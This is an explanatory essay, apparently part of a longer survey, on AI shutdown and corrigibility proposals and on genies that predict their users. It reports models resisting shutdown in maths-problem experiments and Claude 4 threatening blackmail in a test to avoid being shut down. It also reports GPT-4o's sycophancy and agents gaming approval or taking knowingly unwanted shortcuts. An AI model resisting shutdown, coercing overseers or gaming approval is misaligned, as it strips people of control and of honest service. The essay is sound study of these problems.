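| With a stop command | 99 | 5 | 94 | 99 |
| Without one | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves the command out. The correction fully compensates it for a shutdown, however bad that shutdown would be. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that the agent will not accept any loss, however small, to make sure that its successors and subsystems shut down. It also won't give up anything to fix a loose wire in its own shutdown button, because it acts as if it were certain that nobody will ever press the button.

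The same false certainty gives the agent a reason to press the button after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. E[U_N | not pressed] is then 10, so the agent builds the arm. It could use the same method to treat any gamble, however poor, as a sure win.

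*Utility indifference* describes a variation that gives the two utility functions fixed weights, such as 75 and 25 per cent, regardless of the actual probability of a press. Such an agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning. Soares and colleagues suspected that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might prevent this. They thought the agent's lack of any motive to preserve the shutdown would be harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

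### Learners that ignore interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong obtained a more positive result for the simpler problem of pausing a learning agent without teaching it to avoid being paused. Suppose a robot earns 10 an hour in the yard and 7 indoors, but its operators pause it half the time it is in the yard. An algorithm called Q-learning values a place by the best action available there, so it still values the yard at 10 and the robot keeps working outside. A similar algorithm, SARSA, learns from what the agent actually did next, so it would come to value the yard at about 5 and the robot would stay indoors.

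Orseau and Armstrong showed how to alter SARSA so that it ignores interruptions too. This is a practical solution to the problem of pausing for the agents they studied. *Utility indifference* points out that it works because these agents cannot foresee interruptions. A Q-learner is built to assume that it will always take the best action, so it cannot expect to be interrupted. But an AI that could plan how to paint the world's cars would probably know that its operators can stop it.

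### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start instead from the idea that an AI should be unsure what the person wants and should treat a press of the switch as evidence about it. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The robot's goal is to make U as high as possible, but it doesn't know what U is. It has three options: act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, for a value of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

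Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human knows which value is correct and vetoes the action if it is harmful.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

The robot waits, because the veto removes an expected loss of 4 and costs nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a rational human never has a reason to disable the switch. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

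Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

The first quantity is the advantage over switching off, here 8, and the second is the advantage over acting at once, here 4. Both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

This is an improvement on indifference, because the robot wants the switch to work. If the wire came loose, the robot would lose the 4 points that the veto is worth, so it would give up as many as 4 points to mend it. For the same reason, it would want to be able to stop any subagent whose plans a person might sensibly veto.

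The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e,

which beats acting at once only if e is below one third. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it waits only if the human errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. The toddler in the car is an extreme case, and there the robot is right not to wait. If presses have nothing to do with whether the action is good, waiting is never better than the best of the other choices. The robot therefore needs some model of the person at the switch, which a behaviourist genie would largely lack.

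### When the AI has learned everything it can

A robot has a reason to wait because it is uncertain, but it can reduce that uncertainty in other ways. Researchers at MIRI call this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the robot can study the person for a week and learn whether the action is worth +10 or −20. It will then act only if the action is good. This plan is worth 8 in expectation and needs no switch. If the person would choose wrongly 10 per cent of the time, waiting for a veto is worth only 8 − 1.2 = 6.8. The robot therefore expects to do better by avoiding the switch until it has finished learning, although it is still uncertain today.

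This would do no harm if the robot learned what the person really wanted, since the only vetoes it avoided would be mistakes. But it can consider only the possibilities its designers gave it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Soares and colleagues gave a similar example in 2015, of an AI that maximises people's internal satisfaction. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. It might treat a person running towards the switch as evidence about which drug to use, but not as evidence that its goal is wrong, because it has no such hypothesis.

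A defender can reply that this is an objection to the AI's initial hypotheses, not to uncertainty. If those hypotheses include what people really want, an AI that is still learning has a reason to keep the switch, and one that has learned everything no longer needs it. The AI would also be foolish to wait for better evidence from the week of study when somebody is reaching for the switch now, because that is already strong evidence about the plan it was about to carry out.

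Thorstad adds that even a confident AI should give heavy weight to a request to stop, because it is a credible warning of disaster. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −900. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.9. Then a person who errs 2 per cent of the time asks it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the chance of disaster rises to about 33 per cent, and the expected value falls to about −291.

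The defender's reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up much of what people want from a switch. People want one mainly in case the designers made a mistake, and one likely mistake is leaving the right answer out of the AI's hypotheses. Designers who could be sure they had included it would already have made good progress on value identification. Thorstad's argument has the same limit, since it works only if the AI would count the outcome the person fears as a disaster. So uncertainty gives an AI good reason to accept correction while it has much to learn, but much less reason if it was set to learn the wrong thing.

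### Having no preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for the source of the problem in the agent's preferences. According to Thorstad, Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He makes six assumptions, most of them standard principles of rational choice. One of the others is that the agent cares only about the consequences of its actions, not about whether it has tampered with the button. He then proves that if the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one, it will reliably try to prevent a press. With the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause one.

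Thorstad doubts that this would happen after a request. His dog would rather eat what it finds on the pavement, but drops it when he tells it to. An agent that cares about people's wishes may likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when somebody asks, so Thornley's assumption about tampering would be false of it. Thorstad grants that agents will not always do what people want, but he thinks it is a much stronger claim that they would care so little about people's wishes that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

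Thornley's theorem applies only to agents that prefer one of the two cases, which also suggests a remedy. He proposes agents that prefer one possible history to another only if the two are equally long. Such an agent wants to do well in whatever time it has, but has no preference about how long that time is.

Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose an agent were indifferent between a short life with one coin and a long life with five. It prefers a long life with six coins to a long life with five, so it would also prefer the long life with six coins to the short life, and would make an effort to live longer. If it instead has no preference between the original two lives, adding a coin to the long one need not create a preference.

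Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026 in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can delay its shutdown by stepping on a particular square. They measured how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lifespans l, using the formula

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l).

With two possible lifespans, an agent that chooses each half of the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer life nine times out of ten scores about 0.47. A second measure is the number of coins the agent collected as a share of the most it could have collected in a life of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

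However, such agents give up longer lives that would be useful. If a short life offers one coin and a long life offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100 and a neutral one averages 50.5. Thorstad calls this a high safety tax and notes that it can grow without limit. Cullen and colleagues know about the problem. It might matter less for a genie, whose task is supposed to end anyway, but a genie that stopped half of the time with half of the cars unpainted would frustrate its users.

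*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If the AI escaped human control and reached its own off switch, it would press it, revealing a dangerous ability without doing harm. The proposal deliberately breaks the third requirement, and Soares and colleagues had warned that such an AI would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious.

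### Corrigibility above or instead of the task

The remaining proposals give the AI a direct reason to be corrigible. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses five separate scores, which reward the AI for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large effects and doing its task. The AI maximises a weighted sum of them,

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

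with the weights in descending order and far enough apart that obedience wins any conflict. Suppose the weights are 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the first score from 1 to −1, which costs 10 points. The AI could gain at most 8.2 points from the other four scores together, so it always waits.

Nayebi proves that, in a one-round version of the off-switch game, the best policy under such weights meets all the requirements that apply to a single round. Because waiting has its own reward, the result doesn't depend on the AI being uncertain about its goal, and it holds even if the human makes mistakes. In a version with many rounds, every subagent inherits the same five scores, which directly addresses the gap that utility indifference left.

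The drawback of this guarantee is that the AI always proposes its next step and waits, so its operators have to judge everything it does, and they have time for only so many checks. Nayebi also proves that an AI can meet the requirements and still do more harm than good on average. The proof that people benefit assumes that the overseer switches the AI off whenever its plan looks worse than stopping.

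In practice, developers would have to train models to estimate the five scores. Nayebi shows that the chance of failure in one round is at most proportional to the errors in the estimated scores and in the AI's planning. This bound uses the largest error over all possible histories, so the estimates must be accurate even for the strange options nobody thought of that cause unforeseen maximums. Nayebi describes the remaining challenge as the ordinary one of covering enough cases in the data, but for a powerful maximiser, covering enough cases is much of the original problem.

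The theorem for many rounds also has a condition that is easy to overlook. Let γ be the value to the AI of a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. One of the safety margins is at most α₄, and the theorem requires it to exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄) × γ/(1 − γ).

The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so this quantity is more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ), and the condition can hold only if γ is below one ninth. An AI that discounts the future so steeply could hardly plan a long job. The upper bound on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so it soon guarantees nothing unless the errors are tiny. The single-round proof doesn't have this defect.

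Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break the requirements, because such a program would also solve the halting problem. Checking a finished AI over a limited number of steps is feasible.

Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. An AI with no separate task to protect would lose nothing by stopping, and would have a reason to maintain its button and to build only subagents that obey it. But a maximiser can take a sole goal to an extreme. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Harms's AI would need some form of mild optimisation, and its designers would still have to define corrigibility.

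### Do trained models resist being stopped?

Most of these arguments start from an agent with a known utility function, but developers train their models and can't be sure what the models have learned. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved a theorem about an agent in a situation it never met in training. The agent can either shut down or go on to other new states. If it has learned a reward function that favours shutting down, and it cares enough about the future, then swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state it could keep returning to gives a function that favours carrying on and fits the training equally well. With nine such states to choose from, at most about one in ten of the functions that fit the training would favour shutting down.

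Moving from there to a prediction means assuming that every function that fits the training is equally likely, which Thorstad argues is wildly unrealistic. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is very unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across one, because it has learned what stealing is. A model might generalise from earlier requests to stop in the same way. Thorstad also responds to the claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself, arguing that an AI may have many goals and that a catastrophe would badly harm some of them, such as human welfare. These are good reasons not to treat resistance as inevitable, though they don't show that a particular model has learned to stop when asked.

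The most thorough experiment that Thorstad discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

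Those models had instructions to finish the problems but none to accept the shutdown, so they may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the user made clear that it should accept the shutdown even if it could not finish, and fell to 2 per cent when that instruction took priority over all others.

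Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. Telling the models exactly how to let the shutdown happen eliminated the resistance. So did telling them that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model with a strong drive to survive should have kept resisting when given that reason, so confusion about the task seems to explain most of the original result, though it may not explain all of it. Schlatter's team found more resistance when the permission to shut down was in the developer's instructions than in the user's, although models are supposed to give the developer's instructions more weight.

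Another well-known case is harder to explain by an unclear order. In a test, Anthropic's Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A single invented scenario gives little idea of how often a deployed model would do this.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and some future ones probably will. He denies that this is strong evidence that they would resist when continuing would be catastrophic, because Schlatter's models did no harm by solving another maths problem. That seems right, and the good results after clearer instructions have the same limitation. A model that stops between two maths problems has no subagents to recall and no half-finished work to make safe, and those are the difficult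 parts of the order in Yudkowsky's nanomachine example.

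## A genie that predicts what its user would say

Yudkowsky's ten people, with their 440 checks a day, could not supervise every step of an AI repainting the world's cars. Christiano proposed that the AI should predict most of their answers. This design depends heavily on modelling the user's mind, so it is nearly the opposite of a behaviourist genie.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, in comments on Arbital at the end of 2015, about how much harm a wrong prediction would do and whether a correct one could also be dangerous.

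### Replacing most of the questions

Christiano starts with a genie that is safe as long as people stay involved, and builds what he calls a pseudo-genie from it. Whenever the original would consult its user, or give the user a chance to step in, the pseudo-genie asks the user with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts the user's response and acts as if the user had given it. If it asked one time in 100, the 440 daily checks would be enough for 44,000 decisions.

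He thought a genie without such predictions would soon need an impractical amount of human work. People making a long-term decision would want advice from other AI systems, which would need human decisions too. If every decision required advice from three systems, and each system required a decision of its own, people would have to make 243 decisions at the fifth level alone.

Christiano made two claims about the pseudo-genie. The weak claim is that it will fail catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or the original genie would also have failed catastrophically. This seems almost true by construction, since two genies that receive the same answers do the same things. But no predictor is always right, and Christiano acknowledged that the weak claim might therefore seem irrelevant.

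The strong claim is that, as long as the user behaves sensibly, an inaccurate prediction is catastrophic only if it seems "obviously and badly wrong", so ordinary misjudgements of what the user wants would be tolerable. Christiano set aside one exception, in which the AI comes to believe it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user. It might then predict absurd answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the real user.

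### Why a wrong guess might do little harm

An unforeseen maximum is dangerous because the AI pursues the wrong goal with all its skill. Christiano argued that misjudging a person doesn't usually make an AI do this. A pseudo-genie that mistakes which pink its user has in mind will paint some cars the wrong pink until the user sees them and objects. He wrote that anyone who thinks such errors are catastrophic has to explain why they would lead to "intelligent optimization of alien goals".

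For example, he expected that, apart from exceptional cases, a pseudo-genie would never predict an instruction that would foreseeably kill the user giving it. It would not need a complete account of human values or a precise definition of dying to get this right. He asked whether losing control of one's machines was much subtler than that. He also thought an AI could learn to flag any instruction with a 1 per cent chance of provoking a vigorous objection, and that this would catch most of the instructions people would object to.

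In another post on Arbital, Christiano called this broader family of designs act-based agents, because they rely on the user's short-term preferences about what to do. The family includes approval-directed agents, which take the action the user would most approve of, and imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take. He compared the correct interpretation of a user's wishes to a point surrounded by a massive crater. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate the answer, which over time leads it to the correct interpretation.

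The crater comparison implies almost the opposite of the phone number comparison, in which one wrong digit reaches a stranger. Both could be right, because the phone number represents a goal that somebody writes down once, while an act-based agent keeps receiving corrections. The crater comparison holds only if the first mistakes leave somebody alive and able to correct them.

Act-based agents also have only as much foresight as their users. If people can't understand how an action would help them, the agent doesn't take it. Christiano thought users could keep up, because they could take days over a decision that an AI made in seconds, get help from other AIs, and delegate to people they trusted.

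### Plans that a person would approve by mistake

Yudkowsky's most serious objection was that the AI could predict its user perfectly and still kill him. If it searches for a plan that the user would accept, it may find one that he would accept only because he misunderstands it. The AI's prediction that he would say yes is correct, so the weak claim's condition about inaccurate predictions does not cover the case.

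Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that looks better to the user than any good plan does. An AI that considers 1,000 plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. An AI that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and, if it picks the plan with the highest predicted approval, will carry it out. The risk rises because the AI considers more plans, even though the user is no less reliable.

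This objection applies directly to approval-directed agents, which rank actions by predicted approval. It is weaker against the pseudo-genie, which predicts the instruction its user would give, because a person choosing an instruction considers few options and would rarely think of such a disaster. Christiano relied on this difference. He agreed that something might go wrong if an AI optimised its plans to avoid looking objectionable, but said that such optimisation should never happen.

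But a pseudo-genie also copies the original genie's faults. If the original drafts plans, submits them for approval and favours the drafts most likely to pass, it is already searching for plans that win approval, and the real user may already be approving some by mistake. The weak claim still holds, since the original genie was not safe either, but it then gives little reassurance. Ryan Carey made a similar distinction in the comments on Arbital. He thought actions near the good ones may well be good if the AI draws them from roughly the range of things people do, as a quantiliser would, but he expected unforeseen maximums and edge instantiation to return if the AI optimises.

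Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, which ranks genies partly by how well they model their users, suggests a partial defence. At the level "Do What You Know I Understood", the AI models what people believe and tells them when its prediction of a plan's effects differs from theirs. Somebody about to approve a fatal plan would then learn that it was fatal. However, an AI that gained from approval would have a reason to describe the difference in the least alarming way.

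### Reasonable predictions that are badly wrong

Yudkowsky (2015) answered both of Christiano's claims in a comment dated 31 December. He asked who gets to decide that a prediction is obviously wrong. In his example, a person can look into ten barrels and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, but that barrel contains white balls, and the person is appalled that anyone could confuse the two.

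The AI has reasoned well from what it knew. After nine reds out of nine, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, gives a probability of 10/11, or about 91 per cent, that the next answer is red. The barrels represent parts of human values that don't follow from one another, so a person's earlier answers give little information about the next. One of Yudkowsky's examples elsewhere in the exchange is people's reluctance to give everything to a blackmailer. He concluded that the reason to keep consulting people is the gap between what they find obvious and what a good modeller would infer.

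Christiano had addressed a related objection under his post on act-based agents. As he reported it, Yudkowsky feared that an AI would learn to predict people as maximisers of expected utility, get their values slightly wrong, and conclude that they would endorse something that killed them. Christiano was unconvinced because a person would find this prediction comically bad, but he allowed that it might seem so partly because we are humans predicting humans.

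The barrels show why that concession matters for an AI that has learned about people from a few hundred answers. An AI that has read much of what people have written is like one that has looked into a very large number of barrels, so it would know without asking that people object to being killed. It could still be wrong about a kind of question that nobody had discussed.

Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky imagines an important remark that the user would make at least once in 100 rounds of instructions. In any one round, silence is by far the most likely response, so an AI that always acts on the most likely response predicts silence 100 times and never predicts the remark. In a similar example, he imagines a person who has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a fault at each of ten independent checks. The most likely result of each check is that the person misses the fault, but the chance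 of missing it all ten times is only about 3 per cent. He thought this exact case was unlikely, because people tend to miss the same fault repeatedly.

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that after 99 silent rounds, a good predictor should assign the remark a very high probability. A simpler repair is to draw each predicted response at random according to its probability. If the probabilities are accurate and take account of everything said so far, the simulated user will make the remark as often as the real one. However, the AI will occasionally act on a response to which it assigned a very low probability, such as permission to use poisonous paint. Neither answer helps much with Yudkowsky's last variation, in which there is no final round and things get slightly worse over a million simulated rounds.

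The pseudo-genie's occasional real questions would catch some errors. If it asks one time in 20 and repeats the same mistake 100 times, the chance that at least one repetition reaches the user is over 99 per cent. If it makes the mistake only once, the chance is 5 per cent, which is too low when the mistake can't be undone. Yudkowsky pointed out that a user who missed the previous 19 exchanges may also answer differently than if they had taken part in them.

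Yudkowsky still accepted most of the weak claim, provided that "good enough" predictions meant really accurate ones and not merely reasonable ones. He thought that turning a genie that could predict its orders reliably and in full into a pseudo-genie would take much less effort than building the genie had. He mainly doubted that any AI people ought to build would predict its orders that well at the most critical moments. Christiano thought it wouldn't need to, because the remaining errors would be mild.

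### Training models on predicted approval

Developers now use predictions of human approval on a large scale. In RLHF, the usual way of training on human feedback, a reward model learns to predict approval from people's choices between pairs of answers. The trained language model is closer to an approval-directed agent than to a pseudo-genie, because training favours whatever answers the reward model rates highest. Researchers can therefore test whether harder optimisation finds answers that the reward model overrates.

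Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons are expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for people and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those pairs to predict its labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest.

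As they optimised harder, the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. These formulas fit the gold reward R:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation undermines the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, best-of-n sampling gives these results:

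| d | Answers compared, n | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

The number of answers, n, comes from the exact formula for this method, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted the gold reward for values up to 60,000.

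Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Similarly, a straight line may predict a person's taste for sugar well up to two spoonfuls but fail beyond that. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not explain the fall, because the gold reward would then keep rising, as in the benign case of Goodhart's law.

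Larger reward models and more data improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy sooner. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same d. That is mildly reassuring, though the researchers tried only two sizes. They also cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

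Developers can now skip the separate reward model and train a language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also described these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward. Overoptimization therefore doesn't depend on an explicit score to maximise.

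### Asking people again

Fresh human judgements ought to help, much as the pseudo-genie's occasional real questions do. Gao and colleagues worked out how much they would help under simple assumptions. Suppose developers divide the training into k stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each stage. If each stage covers a distance d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gold reward is

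k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the gain from asking again. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a model trained in a single stage returns to its starting reward when d reaches about 7.4. Dividing the same training into two stages would give a reward of about 2.6. The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of stages, because the reward would then grow without limit, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when the stages became too short.

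Collecting more comparisons at the start helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing the best of many possible answers, whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain over the original model is at most

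σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. A developer who allows more divergence without collecting more comparisons soon has nothing further to gain, and one who collects more comparisons without allowing more divergence can't make full use of them.

The logarithm arises because M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the highest of a large number of normally distributed rewards rises only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, Aouad and colleagues increased M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, which raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, a √(log M) curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 57.1 per cent for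 a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence that returns diminish sharply is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

Their proof also helps to explain why over-optimisation is harmful. It uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected reward, given the comparisons. If the comparisons give no information about an answer, it gets an average score, so maximising this proxy may stop improving results but can't make them worse on average. Trained proxies do worse because they give some unfamiliar answers scores that the data do not justify. This is consistent with the success of the pessimistic reward model, which gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

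### When people approve of the wrong thing

All these experiments use another model in place of people, so they can't show what happens when people themselves approve by mistake. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to *appear* to grasp a ball, in work that Christiano co-authored in 2017. The people giving the feedback liked what they saw, so a perfect prediction of their ratings would have rewarded the trick.

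Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

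Both sides of the Arbital dispute could cite this case as support. As Yudkowsky feared, optimising for approval produced behaviour that people would reject if they saw it clearly, and tests that relied on users' approval did not reveal the problem. But it was also the sort of failure Christiano expected, because people noticed it quickly and reversed it, and flattery is very different from intelligently pursuing an alien goal. The model's limited abilities probably helped, since it could not stop OpenAI from withdrawing it.

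### Barnett's argument

By 2023, GPT-4 could sensibly answer many questions about what people want. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished between an AI that understands human values, an AI that cares about them, and an explicit function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. To him, solving value identification meant producing that function.

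An AI could understand values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 did provide something like one, because when asked, it would say whether an outcome was good or bad nearly as reliably as an average person. He expected later models that could also handle images to serve as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as human judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the whole alignment problem was solved.

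The argument applies to the cauldron, since GPT-4 could have listed most of what the broom's goal omits. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at such a task. He thought complexity of value mainly showed that an AI has to learn human values, since nobody can write them down from scratch.

### The genie knows but doesn't care

The usual reply is "The genie knows, but doesn't care", the title of an essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He said complexity matters because the designer has to get something complicated into the AI's preferences, which is harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might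 need them, though they were never the main obstacle.

Barnett replied that he had said nothing about superintelligences failing to understand people, and that Yudkowsky was answering someone else's argument. A commenter then restated the disagreement in terms both sides could use, saying that if GPT-4 can judge outcomes, a very short program can point to human values by telling the AI to ask GPT-4 what is good. Another commenter objected that an equally short program could tell the AI to call a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment.

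The comparison is a little unfair, as later replies pointed out. A stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the AI and use everything it knows. But the phone call does show that neither program gives the AI a reason to act on the answer it receives.

Another reply in the same discussion explains why understanding might come more easily than caring. Training can correct an AI's false beliefs about economics or human psychology because those beliefs lead to failed predictions. Wrong preferences need not make its predictions worse, so predicting well does not correct them.

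A further objection is that better understanding also makes wrong goals easier to specify. Suppose an AI's knowledge of the world shortens the description of what people want from 1,000 bits to 50, but shortens the description of a harmful goal that fits the training equally well to 40. A learner that halves a goal's weight for every extra bit will still favour the harmful goal by 2^10, or about 1,000 to one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether harmful goals are simpler, but a short description of the right goal isn't enough if a harmful goal that fits equally well has a shorter one.

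Some commenters questioned whether the division between predicting and caring applies to language models. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and to flatter people less, and one commenter considered this evidence of control over its motives. The coding agents that admitted that their shortcuts were not what the user wanted are evidence that the division does apply, because they knew this and took the shortcuts anyway. The same model could behave in both ways in different situations.

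### What the older texts support

Barnett quotes several texts in which MIRI's researchers treat specifying values as a hard problem in its own right. In 2016 Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He began his list of difficulties in a 2017 talk about the cauldron with everything that the broom's goal left out. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as communicating to an AI where a category such as "good" begins and ends.

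In his 2015 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that the genies people ought to build could reliably predict their users at critical moments, and he counted this among their main disagreements. He was writing about early, limited AIs, so the doubt is compatible with his statement about superintelligence. But it also suggests that he expected useful predictions of human judgement to be scarce when designers most needed them. Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky foresaw AI reaching GPT-4's command of language so early, and that this changed some of their models.

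Other texts support Yudkowsky just as clearly. MIRI's technical agenda, in a passage that Barnett also quotes, says that even if a system is smart enough to work out the intended goals, its makers must still build it to pursue them. Bostrom had said much the same in 2014. The older argument did not predict that advanced AIs would misunderstand people, and Barnett explicitly warned against reading it that way.

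So Barnett seems right that MIRI expected two difficulties and that language models have greatly reduced the first. Whether they have removed it depends on how the AI will use the function. Barnett defines value identification as specifying a utility function that an AI can safely optimise. Answering questions about ordinary outcomes does not test whether the function is safe to optimise, because nobody has searched through those outcomes for ones that the model overrates.

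He replies that it would be unreasonable to require better than human-level judgement, and that MIRI's older texts did not require it. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* does describe the missing information as all the judgements its reader would make. A person who could plainly see that his mother had been thrown from a burning building would judge that outcome correctly, and so would GPT-4. But a maximiser would show either judge whichever of a billion plans looked best to that judge, even if the plan had faults the judge could not see. Another commenter on Barnett's post accepted that current models care about people's preferences to some extent, but asked whether this would survive much stronger optimisation. The curves Gao and colleagues measured suggest that a learned judge needs either a limit on how hard the AI searches or regular correction by people.

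## The behaviourist genie: a design that does not model minds

A behaviourist genie is an AI whose makers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. A genie that predicts its user's answers has no such restriction. In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Yudkowsky applies the restriction to people and other AIs, and partly to the genie's own mind.

The approved models could be very crude. Suppose the genie is about to spray-paint a car while a man stands nearby. It might treat him as an object of about 70 kilograms that moves at up to two metres per second and steps back from a loud noise nine times out of ten. Those figures are enough to keep the paint off him, but the genie can't use them to work out why he is standing there or what he would think if the sprayer stopped.

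Arbital explains the name by comparing the genie to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his followers, who studied what people did and avoided talking about what went on in their minds. The name does not refer to training an AI by reward or judging it by its behaviour. In earlier drafts preserved on LessWrong, Yudkowsky called the design a mindblind genie or a Butlerian genie. "Butlerian" refers to a commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against building machines that resemble a human mind. He described the design as a tentative idea.

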